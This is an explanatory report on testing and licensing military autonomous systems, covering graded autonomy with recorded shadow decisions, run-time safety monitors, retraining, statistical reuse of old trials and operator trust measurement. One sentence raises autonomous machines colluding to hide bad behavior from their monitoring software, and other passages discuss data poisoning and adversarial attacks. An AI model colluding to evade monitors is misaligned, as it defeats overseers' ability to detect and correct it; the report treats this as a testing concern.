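To compare results over several years, testers need a fixed standard of good behavior, which Tate and colleagues call a *normative oracle*. It consists of an answer key that defines good and bad behavior, a way of comparing the machine's behavior with the key, and a score. An oracle can judge behavior without specifying the best action in advance. For example, choosing a good path through rough ground is difficult, but it is easy to see afterward whether a truck got stuck. Some oracles would be software, and others would be panels of experts.

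The companion volume describes four kinds of evidence that testers could collect this way:

- proofs or other properties that come from the design;
- a record of steady or improving behavior;
- repairs that fix the intended problem without causing new ones;
- acceptable behavior in situations outside the machine's previous experience.

The evidence from repairs is the most original. If engineers predict that a change will stop the truck from braking for shadows, and the change works, they probably understand the truck. If three changes in a row make no difference, they probably don't, even if the truck has never hit anything. A record of improvement is easier to misread, because engineers tend to fix the faults their tests reveal. Scores on those tests will then rise whether or not the truck has improved elsewhere.

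Tate and Sparrow offer a partial remedy, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper. They would consider a system dependable to the extent that testers have tried as hard as possible to prove it isn't, and failed. They contrast this with the usual practice of doing the least testing that can show a system has met a threshold. In his briefing, Tate describes a tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that could help. It runs the autonomy software in simulation, fits a statistical model to the results, looks for places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance, and assigns extra trials there. How much confidence the testing justifies depends on the testers' effort and skill, so an official reading the case has to judge both.

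The evidence for separate parts also has to fit together. In the companion volume's example of a driverless tractor-trailer, one component detects stop signs, another works out their position, and a third decides to stop. The positioning software needs a detector that works 99.999% of the time at 40 meters. The detector is specified to work 99.999% of the time at 50 meters, so its specification meets that requirement. Proving 99.999% reliability with 95% confidence by trials alone would take about 300,000 signs without a miss.

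A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts has a good license. A delivery drone might have one licensed program for finding its position and another for following roads around trees and wires, and still fly into a moving car because neither license covered moving obstacles. Tate and colleagues admit that even the literature on safety, the most advanced field, offers few concrete ways to combine licenses for parts into a license for a system. They also say that testing had not advanced enough by 2016 to support fielding autonomous systems that can learn. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends processes for combining evidence and validating systems continuously, but an official still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

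### Widening permission in stages

Permission is hardest to justify for machines that are too dangerous to test realistically and too complicated to simulate well. Porter and colleagues give the example of a robot that would replace a neurosurgeon. It would have to diagnose patients, plan treatment and operate, and a small error in a simulation's physics could make the result wrong by a millimeter, which is enough to matter in brain surgery. Hospitals have the same problem with residents, so they let them do lower-risk work under an experienced supervisor and ask them what they would do in higher-risk cases. As residents show competence, they get less supervision and harder work.

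The roadmap's version for machines is called *graded autonomy with limited capability fielding*. The developer builds the machine with all its abilities. Testers formally test the least risky ability that would be useful by itself, and the military fields the machine for that task only. While it does the task, the machine also records "shadow decisions", which are what it would have done with the abilities it isn't allowed to use. Reviewers study these records and decide whether to permit the next ability, at first under supervision.

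Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous multi-role fighter aircraft. Their example ends with the aircraft's first attacks, and the last row of the table extends their pattern beyond that point.

| Stage | What the aircraft may do | What it only records |
|---|---|---|
| First fielding | Reconnaissance | Electronic attacks it would have made on enemy equipment |
| Next permission | Electronic attack, if a human approves each engagement | Attacks it would have made without waiting for approval |
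| A possible later permission | Electronic attack with less supervision | Attacks with missiles or bombs |

The military often fields equipment in increments, usually before the next ability exists. The fighter, however, already carries its attack software in the form the manufacturer would deliver, and lacks only permission to use it. Its shadow decisions are therefore relevant, because they come from the software that would later act. But a fault or a hacker might activate an ability nobody has approved, so the lock on that ability needs its own assurance case.

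Unlike a resident, the software doesn't have to learn along the way. Its developers can freeze it and examine the decisions it records. If they change it, testers may have to repeat earlier trials, since a change to the attack software could affect the reconnaissance that the aircraft already has permission to do. The scheme depends on built-in recording, which is easier to add to a modular system.

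This improves on a test range in one respect, because the machine encounters real weather, damaged roads and enemy radars that nobody arranged for it. The military can also use a reconnaissance aircraft while it waits for evidence about the rest.

### Safety software that takes control

Until testers have enough evidence to trust the main software, they can add simpler software that takes over when the machine reaches a set limit. This software might keep an aircraft inside a permitted area or below a certain speed. Porter and colleagues cite a US Air Force project, Testing Autonomy in a Complex Environment (TACE), as an example.

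The takeover has to begin before the aircraft reaches the boundary. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 m/s straight toward the edge of its test area, and the safety software can command a 3 g level turn. The radius of the turn is

r = v² ÷ (g × √(3² − 1)) ≈ 1.4 km

If the safety software needs a second to react, it has to take over at least 1.6 kilometers from the edge of the area, and earlier if there is a tailwind. The aircraft will leave the area if the takeover point is too close to the edge, but if it is too far away, the safety software will interrupt so often that testers learn little about the software being tested.

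Until safety software exists, a human operator can do its job by remote control, but only if they can follow what the machine is doing and react in time. An operator could probably stop a truck driving toward a ditch at walking pace, but not a missile in its last second of flight.

The safety software also needs testing. James Edmondson and Sagar Chaki make this point in the companion volume's appendix on mathematical proof, and they add that a group of autonomous machines might collude to hide bad behavior from the software monitoring them. Tate and Sparrow point out that safety software can also compete with the main software for power and computing time.

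A monitor can even hide the faults that testers are looking for. Tate and colleagues describe a bug in the Boeing 787's transponder. Its developers built a check for misaligned data packets into the routine that handled them, but they set no performance standard for that routine and didn't monitor it in testing. As a result, they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. Similarly, if safety software stops the driverless truck in front of a tree on 30 of 300 trips, the truck may have no collisions even though its main program failed on one trip in ten. Testers should count each takeover as a failure of the main program, and separately count how often the safety software works.

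Some limits are also much easier to program than others. Software can check an aircraft's position and speed with simple instruments, but to stop an attack on an ambulance, it would have to recognize the ambulance. That requires the same kind of perception that testers don't yet trust.

### What unexecuted decisions leave out

Suppose the fighter flies reconnaissance for a season and records 40 occasions on which it would have jammed an enemy radar, and reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them. If the occasions were independent, the testers could say with 95% confidence that the aircraft would choose badly less than about 7% of the time in similar situations. This also assumes that the reviewers know what was on the ground. They could check the records on a test range, but in a war they may have to judge the aircraft's choice from the same uncertain signals that it had.

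The record also ends with the aircraft's first move. If the aircraft had really jammed the radar, the crew might have switched it off, driven it away or called for a missile. Reviewers can't see how the aircraft would have responded, because it carried on taking pictures. David Scheidt and Christine Piatko, who wrote the appendix on requirements in the companion volume to Tate and colleagues, separate three kinds of surroundings: those that don't react to the machine, those that react in predictable ways, and those where others change their behavior over time. Shadow decisions are good evidence about the first kind. They can show whether the aircraft would mistake a civilian radar for a military one, because the radar is the same whether or not the aircraft attacks. But they reveal little about a fight that lasts ten minutes, and the medical comparison is misleading here because a tumor doesn't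 change its behavior in response to the surgeon.

Reconnaissance flights may not put an aircraft in the situations it would face during an attack. A reconnaissance aircraft can keep its distance from a radar that an attacker would have to approach, so it might make 40 sensible choices from 100 kilometers away without ever having to make one from ten kilometers.

Permission to attack with human approval would fill some of these gaps, because the aircraft would then carry out real attacks and have to respond to the results. But it would carry out only the attacks a person approved. The rejected attacks would remain shadow decisions, and these matter most when deciding whether to stop requiring human approval.

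Good conduct at reconnaissance is also weak evidence about attack because success at one task may not carry over to the next. Porter and colleagues propose graded autonomy for machines whose tasks rely on different skills. A resident's care with small procedures, by contrast, gives supervisors some reason to expect care with large ones, because both depend on the same person's habits. The companion volume warns that if a machine can learn, an adversary could teach it bad habits while little is at stake and exploit them later.

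An assurance case can help identify which evidence carries over from one mission to another. The claims that the fighter stays in its assigned airspace and correctly identifies types of radar are part of both the reconnaissance and attack cases, so evidence for them counts in both. The claim that its jamming won't disrupt a nearby hospital's communications is part of only the attack case, and a thousand reconnaissance flights may provide no evidence for it.

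Shadow decisions are more useful for refusing permission than for granting it. If the fighter would have jammed a friendly radar, reviewers can keep the aircraft on reconnaissance and send the recording to the engineers without knowing how the radar's crew would have reacted.

To see how the aircraft handles an opponent who reacts, testers would need exercises, in which the US Air Force uses its own F-35s to play enemy fighters. If the autonomous aircraft doesn't attack them, it may have a fault, or it may have correctly recognized friendly aircraft. Porter and colleagues suggest having the aircraft treat the F-35s as enemies. In a modular system, testers can change the label "F-35" to an enemy type after the perception software has produced it, and the rest of the system will act on the new label. Testers could then watch a whole engagement, with human pilots responding to each move, though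 the exercise wouldn't show whether the aircraft would recognize a real enemy fighter.

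## How can a system stay assured when it changes after fielding?

The official who licenses the mine-clearing robot approves one version of it, based on evidence about that version. A year later, the enemy has a new mine casing, the developer has retrained the detector twice, and sand has scratched the camera lens. Only some of the old evidence still applies, so the army has to decide which trials to repeat. It also needs a way to notice changes that nobody planned.

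### The advice against learning in the field

In 2020, Porter and colleagues advised the Pentagon not to pursue, for now, systems that change how they make decisions during operations. They call "continuous learning" a misnomer because such a system continuously changes, possibly for the worse. A robot that spends a month among buried tin cans might learn to ignore small metal objects, including small mines. Testers would have to test continuously to see whether each change helped, and keep up regression testing as well.

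Another reason is that a single machine gathers too little experience to learn tactics. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, needed about 10,000 years of play to reach a level that takes a person about 10,000 hours. Its developers could run games much faster than real time, but a robot in the field gets only one hour of experience per hour. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient methods would have helped by a factor of two or three, but they still put the gap to useful real-time learning at eight to ten orders of magnitude. That is roughly the difference between 10,000 years and a period of half a minute to an hour.

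Those figures date from 2018 and describe a program that learned its tactics from scratch. A detector that already recognizes 40 kinds of mine may need far fewer examples to learn another, so the argument is weaker for perception than for tactics. But faster learning would not answer the objection about testing and could make the problem worse, because a robot that learns quickly can change more before anyone tests it again.

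Continuous learning also breaks up the evidence. Testers who run 20 trials on each of 100 identical robots have 2,000 trials of one version, but if the robots have been learning separately, they have only 20 of each. (AI agents that accumulate memory can cause a similar problem without any retraining.)

### Retraining in batches

Porter and colleagues recommend batch retraining instead, in which the machines only record new experiences. Suppose several robots encounter the new casing and label it differently. Engineers can identify the objects before adding the recordings to the training data, so people decide what the detector should learn. After regression testing, the whole fleet gets the new version, including robots that have never encountered the new casing.

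The main disadvantage is the delay. Soldiers who encounter the new casing in March may not get the new detector until June. In the meantime, they need another way to detect it, such as hand-held detectors.

Testers also can't repeat every trial for every release. If an engineer replaces a truck's brake pads, the steering tests still hold, but retraining a neural network can change its behavior on any input. Testers can use recordings to compare both versions on the same data. Suppose the new detector finds 30 mines that the old one missed, but misses 12 that the old one found. The overall score has improved, but if ten of those 12 are plastic mines in mud, a unit in a river valley would be better off with the old version. Testers can then focus their live trials on plastic mines in mud.

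### If a system learns in the field anyway

Testers don't decide what the military develops, so Porter and colleagues also propose a fallback. It is modeled on how the services recertify human operators, with frequent simple checks and less frequent thorough ones.

| Level | Who does the check | How often | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The soldiers who use the system | Regularly | Simple diagnostics of whether critical behaviors are within set limits |
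| Battalion | An expert, probably a field service representative | Less often, at regular intervals | More detailed diagnostics |
| Program | The program's developers and testers | At a rate the program sets | A formally tested upgrade that brings every unit back into line |

Checks at the lowest level have to be quick and easy, so they can't be very precise. Suppose a unit buries 20 inert mines each week and reports the robot if it misses three or more. A robot that still finds 95% of mines would fail this check about 8% of the time, so an army with 100 such robots would withdraw seven or eight good ones every week. A robot whose detection rate had fallen to 80% would still pass about one week in five. Burying more mines would make the check more precise, but it would also take time the unit needs for fighting.

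At the battalion level, the field service representative typically works for the manufacturer, so the army would depend on the seller's employee to decide whether the machine was still fit for use. An upgrade at the program level restores a common version, but each robot loses anything useful it learned locally unless the developers include it in the upgrade.

### Recording, moving and protecting the data

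Batch retraining and recertification both depend on cognitive instrumentation, which testers also use to diagnose decisions and review shadow decisions. Early in testing, nobody knows which of the system's internal quantities matter, so engineers may have to record all of them. After fielding, they can record only a core set, but they need to be able to resume recording the others after an accident or an update.

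The recordings then have to get from the field to the developers. Porter and colleagues want virtually every AI-enabled system to have a "built-in infrastructure for recording data" to collect, collate, transmit and store the data securely. They want this in the formal requirements from the start, because software programs that left it until later have had serious trouble.

Transmission alone can be difficult. Suppose the robot's sensors produce ten megabytes a second. An hour's recording is 36 gigabytes, and sending it over a radio link of one megabit per second would take 80 hours. The robot would have to send a selection and keep the rest until someone could collect it. The selection should include a random sample of ordinary cases as well as those where the detector had low confidence. Sending only the low-confidence cases would leave out mines that the detector classified as stones with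 high confidence, which are the most dangerous errors.

An enemy who could read the data might work out how the robot makes its decisions, and one who could alter it might poison the next round of training or hide a fault from testers. Engineers can also use the instrumentation to feed the robot artificial inputs for a training exercise, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could attack it by the same route. Even if the software is encrypted, someone who captures the robot may be able to reconstruct its decisions by giving it enough inputs and watching its responses, so testers also need to check its protections against tampering.

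### How fast can the developers adapt it?

Porter and colleagues suggest making the speed of adaptation a measure of performance. Almost any system seems to adapt quickly if its developer spends enough on data and computing, so testers would set fixed limits on data, time and budget. They would then measure how well the system does the new task and whether it still does the old ones.

For example, testers might give two suppliers the same 200 recordings of a new mine casing, with three weeks and $100,000 each to update their detectors. The first supplier's detector goes from finding 40% of the new mines to 85%, but its detection rate on the old mines falls by one percentage point. The second's goes from 40% to 92%, but its rate on the old mines falls by nine points. If most of the mines in the ground are old, the first supplier has done better.

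Choosing a fair task is harder than setting the budget. Testers could use an ability the program already planned to add, but the developers might have prepared for it. They could ask a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, to invent a tactic. Porter and colleagues would even accept a nonsense task, since the aim is only to measure how well the system learns. Such a task is hard to prepare for but may be a poor guide to how quickly developers can respond to a real weapon. For now, all these tests would measure the developers at least as much as the system.

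The required speed depends on the enemy. An opponent might use *adversarial machine learning* to find a small change to an object's appearance that makes the detector misclassify it. Porter and colleagues assume that an enemy with a copy of the network and enough resources will eventually succeed. Retraining may block one attack, but it leaves the network vulnerable to others and can reduce performance on ordinary inputs. They would therefore measure robustness by the computing power and data an attacker needs to fool the network.

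The attacker has an advantage because an attack only has to work, while developers changing the system must preserve every existing ability and repeat the tests. Porter and colleagues propose a separate software layer that detects attacks, much as an immune system does. Developers could update this layer without changing the certified network, and would train it on attacks they had built against their own system. Because an enemy could learn to fool the layer too, developers would test how well it handles known attacks, how quickly each side can produce new attacks or defenses, and whether attacks built for an old version of the network still work on the next version.

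Opponents can also find tactics that beat a system without manipulating its inputs. OpenAI Five did well early in its first game against professional players, but they worked out its strategy during the game and won. A retrained version defeated the world champions 2–0 the next year. When its developers let the public play against it for a few days, some people found ways to beat it consistently. Those players could try as often as they liked at no risk, which an enemy in a war can't do. But an enemy facing hundreds of identical robots could share what it learned from each encounter.

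The faster an army fixes exploits, the less time its robots are vulnerable. Suppose the enemy needs 60 days to find an exploit for each new version of the robot, and the army then needs 90 days to retrain, test and release a fix. The robots are vulnerable for 90 of every 150 days, or 60% of the time. A 20-day response would reduce that to 20 of every 80 days, or 25%. If the army released a new version every 50 days without waiting for an exploit, the enemy would never have one ready, provided that each release forced the enemy to start again. If old exploits still worked on new versions, frequent releases would achieve very little.

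Testing takes up some of those days. At ten trials a day, it would take a month to run the 299 trials without a failure that support a 1% limit on the failure rate. Soldiers could get the fix sooner if testers could count some of the trials they ran on the previous version.

### What old trials are worth after an update

When a system changes, analysts who use Bayesian methods can apply a *power prior*, which gives old trials less weight than new ones. The method dates from a paper by Ibrahim and Chen in 2000. *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

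P(θ | all data) ∝ L(θ | new data) × L(θ | old data)ʷ × P(θ)

θ is the quantity to estimate, such as the robot's reliability, L is the likelihood of the data for a given θ, and P(θ) is the analyst's belief about θ before seeing any data. The weight w runs from 0 (ignore the old trials) to 1 (count them in full).

Take the earlier illustration, with a uniform prior (every reliability equally likely at the start) and 58 successes in 58 trials. If the updated version has succeeded in all n of its own trials, the formula reduces to:

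P(reliability > 95%) = 1 − 0.95^(58w + n + 1)

Before the update, w is 1 and n is 0, so the probability is about 95%. If the update halves the weight of the old trials, the probability falls to about 79%, and 29 new successes bring it back to 95%. If the old trials get no weight, the testers need 58 new successes. The table gives these results for several weights. The last two columns show how likely the new version is to pass all its trials if its true reliability is 90%, which is too low, or 99%, which is better than required.

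| Weight of old trials | Probability just after the update | New successes needed | A 90% reliable version passes | A 99% reliable version passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 | Always | Always |
| 0.9 | 93% | 6 | 53% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 14 | 23% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 29 | 5% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 43 | 1% | 65% |
| 0 | 5% | 58 | 0.2% | 56% |

At a weight of 0.9, a bad update is more likely than not to pass. At a weight of 0, almost no bad updates pass, but nearly half of the good ones fail at least once and need more testing. At a weight of 0.5, one failure raises the number of new trials from 29 to 63.

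All of these figures assume independent trials.

Choosing the weight is harder than doing the arithmetic, because it depends on how similar the two versions are in the ways that affect success, and testers run trials partly to find that out. The size of a software change is a poor guide to that similarity. Retraining might alter millions of parameters and barely affect the robot's behavior, while a change to a single threshold could make it miss half the mines.

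*A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes the usual ways to set the weight given to old data. Experts can choose it beforehand, analysts can base it on how far the old and new results conflict, or they can estimate it along with the reliability. For a robot, the best-informed experts are probably the engineers who made the update, and they have an interest in a high weight. Checking for a conflict requires new trials, which the testers hoped to avoid, and a few trials may not reveal one. For example, a version with 90% reliability gets through its first six trials without a failure more than half the time.

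If analysts estimate the weight, the answer can depend heavily on the formula they use. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) evaluates a medical test for premature birth using data from outside the main study. One standard formula used 4.4% of the outside evidence on average and another used 21.6%, even though the test performed similarly in both groups of patients. It detected half of the affected patients in each group, and it cleared 98% of the unaffected patients in one group and 96% in the other.

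*Power priors for replication studies* (2022) also reports limits on what data can reveal about the weight. It suggests that researchers may find it more intuitive to compare two hypotheses, one in which the old data count in full and one in which they don't count at all. It also mentions a related method, the *robust mixture prior*, which combines the old evidence with an uninformative prior. Suppose the robot's testers think the old record is equally likely to apply fully to the new version or not at all. They need 16 new successes to get back to 95%, instead of 29. But if the first new trial fails, the probability that the old record applies drops from 50% to about 3%. This sensitivity to an early failure is attractive, though a version with 90% reliability would still pass all 16 trials about 19% of the time.

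Testers can also avoid choosing a weight. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a conservative method in which assessors claim only what they can defend, and the analyst uses the least favorable prior consistent with those claims. Suppose the assessors are 80% sure that the updated robot fails at most 1% of the time, and claim nothing else. If the trials are independent, 38 successes without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time. The assessors still have to justify the 80%, but an official can question a claim about the robot more easily than a weight that appears as an exponent in a formula.

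Drug regulators face a similar problem when companies want to count earlier studies. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) describes a trial that could borrow data from a pilot study. Without borrowing, the trial had a 2.25% chance of a false positive and 87% power. With borrowing, both figures would depend on the pilot study's results and the weight given to them. Test planners could likewise fix the weight before the update arrives and publish the resulting error rates, as in the last two columns of the table.

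It would also help to weight the old evidence separately for each claim. If the update changed only the detector, the old trials of the robot's brakes can keep their full weight, while those of detecting plastic mines in mud may deserve almost none. An assurance case makes this easier because it already lists which evidence supports which claim.

### Measuring how alike two systems are

Researchers at Virginia Tech and partner universities have looked for a more principled way to carry evidence from one system to another. Laura Freeman, one of their leaders, was an outside reviewer of IDA's 2020 roadmap. In *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation*, Wach, Krometis and colleagues (2022) note that testers rarely test the final system or the real mission, and instead use stand-ins such as a prototype or a test range. The researchers use systems theory to describe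 mathematically how far the stand-in is equivalent to the real system or mission, a relation they call a *morphism*. A Bayesian network, a diagram of events linked by conditional probabilities, then carries results from one stage of testing to the next.

Wach and colleagues tried the idea on two drones that used the same image-recognition software and watched cars pass on the same street at the same time. A cheap drone with a 5-megapixel camera represented the prototype, and a better one with a 21-megapixel camera represented the early production model. Their missions were almost identical, but the drones were much less alike. The researchers treated success by the cheap drone as evidence that the better one would succeed.

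The same reasoning could apply to the robot before and after an update. The morphism would describe what had stayed the same, and the Bayesian calculation would turn that into a probability. The difficult step is converting a degree of equivalence into a weight for the power prior. Testers can use the framework to decide what to compare, but so far they still have to set the weight by judgment, because Wach and colleagues don't give a rule for it. The researchers also describe their data set as small and leave the stages after developmental testing to future work.

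The Pentagon's research and engineering office funded that paper. Overlapping groups did later work for DOT&E, which also had a co-author on one of the papers. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that testers of AI must return to earlier stages of testing as a system changes, whereas testers of traditional equipment could usually move straight on. They propose combining results from simulations, prototypes and live trials into a "body of evidence" and recording how realistic each source was. They also suggest that developers who won't hand over raw test data could share summaries. In their example, a map of a detector's errors shows that most occur near the edges of the image. After an update, testers could use such a map to decide where to look first.

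The Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a university partnership led by the Stevens Institute of Technology, covers the more practical Bayesian work in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). Its researchers recommend giving earlier evidence less weight when a system or its surroundings change. They compared several Bayesian ways to combine developmental and operational data on the reliability of the Army's Stryker vehicles. Combining the data helped, but they stress that the results are defensible only if the assumptions are. They also built web applications that let testers try the methods without writing code.

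In one experiment in the same report, researchers used driving simulations to test whether a car's vision system met a list of requirements, and let an algorithm choose how realistic each test should be. The algorithm needed 17 tests to reduce the uncertainty to a set level, compared with ten if every test used the most realistic simulation. But most of the 17 needed little computing, so together they used 63% less. If that result held for live trials, an army could test more of its updates. However, the experiment measured only computing, and it varied the realism of the driving conditions without changing the vision system.

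### Noticing change that nobody planned

A frozen system can also get worse. Its surroundings may change, as when winter comes or the enemy adopts a new casing, creating a mismatch between past and present data that engineers call *drift*. Its hardware can wear out too. Researchers at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center built a simulated camera with a trained object detector, then damaged some pixels, reduced the brightness, and doubled or halved the resolution. These changes affected the detector's performance even though its software stayed the same. The researchers had not yet calibrated the simulation against a real sensor, so the results don't establish how large the effect would be in the field.

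Monitoring outcomes is the most direct way to detect drift, but it requires someone to find out what the right answer was. Soldiers discover a false alarm when they dig and find a tin can, but they may not discover a missed mine until it explodes, if ever. A robot that gradually stopped detecting mines with a new casing would give fewer warnings, and someone reading only the log might conclude that the area had fewer mines.

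Monitoring inputs is easier because nobody has to label them. The software compares recent sensor data with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. But the size of the difference doesn't always show whether the detector will make errors. Rain might change the average brightness of every image without affecting the detector, while a new casing could defeat it and hardly change the averages. Tracking many quantities also makes false alarms more frequent. If the monitor tracks 50 independent quantities, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, it will raise at least one alarm on about 40% of days when nothing has changed.

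Testers may do better to track combinations of conditions. The center's researchers developed a tool called CODEX that identifies which combinations appear in a dataset. For example, the training data might include plastic mines and wet clay but no plastic mines in wet clay. The researchers found that models performed more erratically on combinations missing from their training data. In the field, a monitor could warn the operator when the robot encountered one of these missing combinations. The monitor would still need to recognize the conditions, which is easy for wet clay and much harder for a new type of mine.

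Most of this was still a plan when the researchers wrote about it. Seif and colleagues report that one goal of DOT&E's 2023 strategy was to track and reduce any loss of performance by systems in use. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) notes that academic researchers had paid little attention to the stages after testing the model itself. A year later, the center's researchers still listed monitoring after deployment among the future uses of CODEX. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends continuous validation, which would make such monitoring part of ordinary testing.

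Someone also has to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. If the robot's monitor reports unfamiliar soil, the commander could restrict the robot to ground its license clearly covers, have soldiers check part of each lane by hand, and send the recordings to the developers. The hand checks would take time but also produce labeled examples that the monitor can't supply, including mines the robot missed.

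## How are operators' trust and their work with the machine measured?

Soldiers who follow the mine-clearing robot have to decide how much of its work to check by hand. They may drive over a mine it missed if they trust it too much, but the robot saves them no time if they trust it so little that they check every meter themselves. Testers therefore have to measure the operators as well as the robot to predict how it will do in the field.

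Razin, Alexander and Haman (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, use the Army's Patriot missile system to illustrate the danger of excessive trust. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries intercepted all nine ballistic missiles they engaged, but they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. The operators had time to examine the tracks, see that these were not missiles and stop the engagements, but the Army had trained them to trust the system. Earlier tests had included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, whereas friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war, many with features missing from the tests. Razin and colleagues say that many factors contributed, and that removing any one of them would have prevented the deaths.

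### Whose trust?

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, argues that people who talk about trust in AI often confuse several needs. A commander who may deploy a system needs justified confidence that it is fit for the mission, which an assurance case is meant to provide. A soldier working beside it needs to rely on it when it works well and stop relying on it when it doesn't. Congress wants a reason to pay for it, and the public wants to know that the military will use it ethically. The same evidence won't satisfy all of them.

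Tate also distinguishes trust, which is a personal attitude, from confidence justified by evidence. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicized that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

Tate defines a trustworthy system as one that dependably does its job and avoids doing undesirable things when used correctly, and that its intended users can be depended on to use correctly. A self-driving car that suddenly needs its driver to act after hours of boredom fails the second condition, however good its software is. Tate therefore rejects the idea that developers can build trust into a machine in the same way as accuracy. Design affects trust, but he expects that developers will often need a good deal of trial and error with real users to find a way of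 working that leads to the right amount of trust.

In one of his examples, AI systems that helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments raised costs in clinical practice without improving detection. Researchers attribute this to a laboratory effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. The same effect could distort operational tests, because soldiers know that testers are watching and may check the robot's work more carefully than they would after a month of war.

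Tate would prefer to talk about "assured trustworthiness and appropriate reliance" instead of "trust". That would be clearer, but the Pentagon has made "trust" official by listing "Warfighter Trust" as a tenet of its 2022 strategy for responsible AI (Mezzacappa, 2025). Testers also have a practical reason to ask operators about their attitudes. They can see soldiers ignoring a robot's warnings, but they may not be able to tell whether the soldiers distrust the warnings or can't read the screen.

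### The Trust of Automated Systems Test

IDA's Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a questionnaire about operators' own attitudes, in which they rate how far they agree with nine statements. Four concern understanding, for example "I understand the system's limitations." Five concern performance, for example "The system performs consistently" and "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds." Researchers calculate a score for each group and one for the whole test.

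Suppose the answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) and each score is an average. One soldier scores 5 for understanding and 3 for performance, while another scores 2.5 for understanding and 5 for performance. Both average 3.9 over the nine statements, so a tester who reported only that figure would miss the difference between them. The first soldier claims to know the robot well and has a low opinion of it, perhaps for good reason. The second is inclined to rely on the robot without understanding it, and probably needs training.

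TOAST's wording avoids treating the machine as a person. Heather Wojton, who led the work, has argued that earlier questionnaires attributed intentions to fairly simple systems, which annoyed operators and led to poor data. Agreeing with any of TOAST's statements raises the score, so a tired soldier who ticks "agree" for every statement will seem to trust the robot even without trusting it. The understanding score also depends on the soldier's own opinion, so it can be high even when the soldier is wrong about the robot's limitations.

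In 2020, Wojton, Porter and colleagues published an initial validation with two independent samples, one of people affiliated with the military and one of civilians. They used factor analysis, which looks for answers that rise and fall together and so may measure the same thing. In both samples, the nine answers formed two groups, one for understanding and one for performance. Scores for both groups also significantly predicted scores on measures of related concepts, which is some evidence that the questionnaire measures trust. But this evidence compares questionnaires with each other, and a soldier who gives favorable answers on both may still switch the robot off.

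### A trial with real choices

In the DOT&E-funded study *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) tested whether TOAST scores match what people do when their choices have consequences. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. Of the 419 people who started, 120 left early and the researchers removed five, leaving 294.

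The participants worked in an imaginary factory, where they had to send full cartridges to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse for refilling. They could let an automated assistant called Helper do the sorting. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% of the time for the other half. Earlier research had suggested that people start to trust a system and use it with confidence when it is right about 70% of the time. Within each group, half read an explanation of how Helper worked, and the rest read a text of similar length that didn't explain it.

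At first, the participants saw one closed box at a time and where Helper planned to send it. They could let Helper send it there, or press the space bar, wait a second, look at the object and sort it themselves. Each correct answer earned a point. Later, they had to choose between giving Helper four objects at once and sorting all four by hand. In this part, they lost between 1 and 100 points for each error, depending on the group of objects. They filled in TOAST before using Helper, after the single objects and after the groups of four.

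After the single objects, people with the poor Helper trusted it less than they had expected to. The drop was about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes, mostly because of the performance statements. People with the good Helper trusted it about as much as they had expected, although the researchers had predicted that their trust would grow.

After the groups of four, trust in both versions of Helper fell by similar amounts, though neither had become less accurate. Participants could no longer overrule Helper on a single object and had begun to lose points for errors, so either change might explain the drop. Porter and Fealing suggest further experiments to separate the two effects, for example by returning to single objects at the end.

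On average, participants settled into a steady pattern of reliance after about 15 of the 49 single objects they completed, though 12% never did. The figure of 15 probably applies only to this simple task, but testers who survey soldiers after their first few hours with a robot may be recording an impression that will soon change.

As the penalty for errors rose, more people sorted by hand, and a logarithmic curve accounted for 78% of the variation in the average choice at each penalty. The main disappointment was that participants' TOAST scores had almost no relation to how strongly they responded to the penalties (r = −0.03). With 294 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.08, so TOAST explained at most about 2% of the variation in this measure of reliance.

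Several features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from this. Each person made at most 15 of these choices, so the measure of reliance is noisy, which makes correlations harder to detect. Porter and Fealing also think the random order of the penalties may have mattered. Someone who lost 50 points in the first group might have stopped using Helper for reasons that had little to do with general trust. Participants could earn at most 50 cents for keeping the penalties low, and only 36 people earned that much. They had less reason to think about their choices than soldiers in a minefield would.

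Even so, the result doesn't support IDA's broader claims for the questionnaire. Three months earlier, in a presentation summary, Porter and Fealing had recommended TOAST for any person using any system, including to predict when operators will misuse or neglect a machine. The July report also concludes that understanding a good system is the key to maintaining trust in it, but it mainly compares the accurate and inaccurate versions of Helper, not people who had read the explanation with people who hadn't.

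### Setting trust against reliance and performance

Porter and Fealing point out that someone may rely on a machine for reasons other than trust, such as boredom or a task that is too hard to do alone. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs under the conditions at hand. To judge this, testers need to measure trust, reliance and performance in at least two conditions where the system performs differently.

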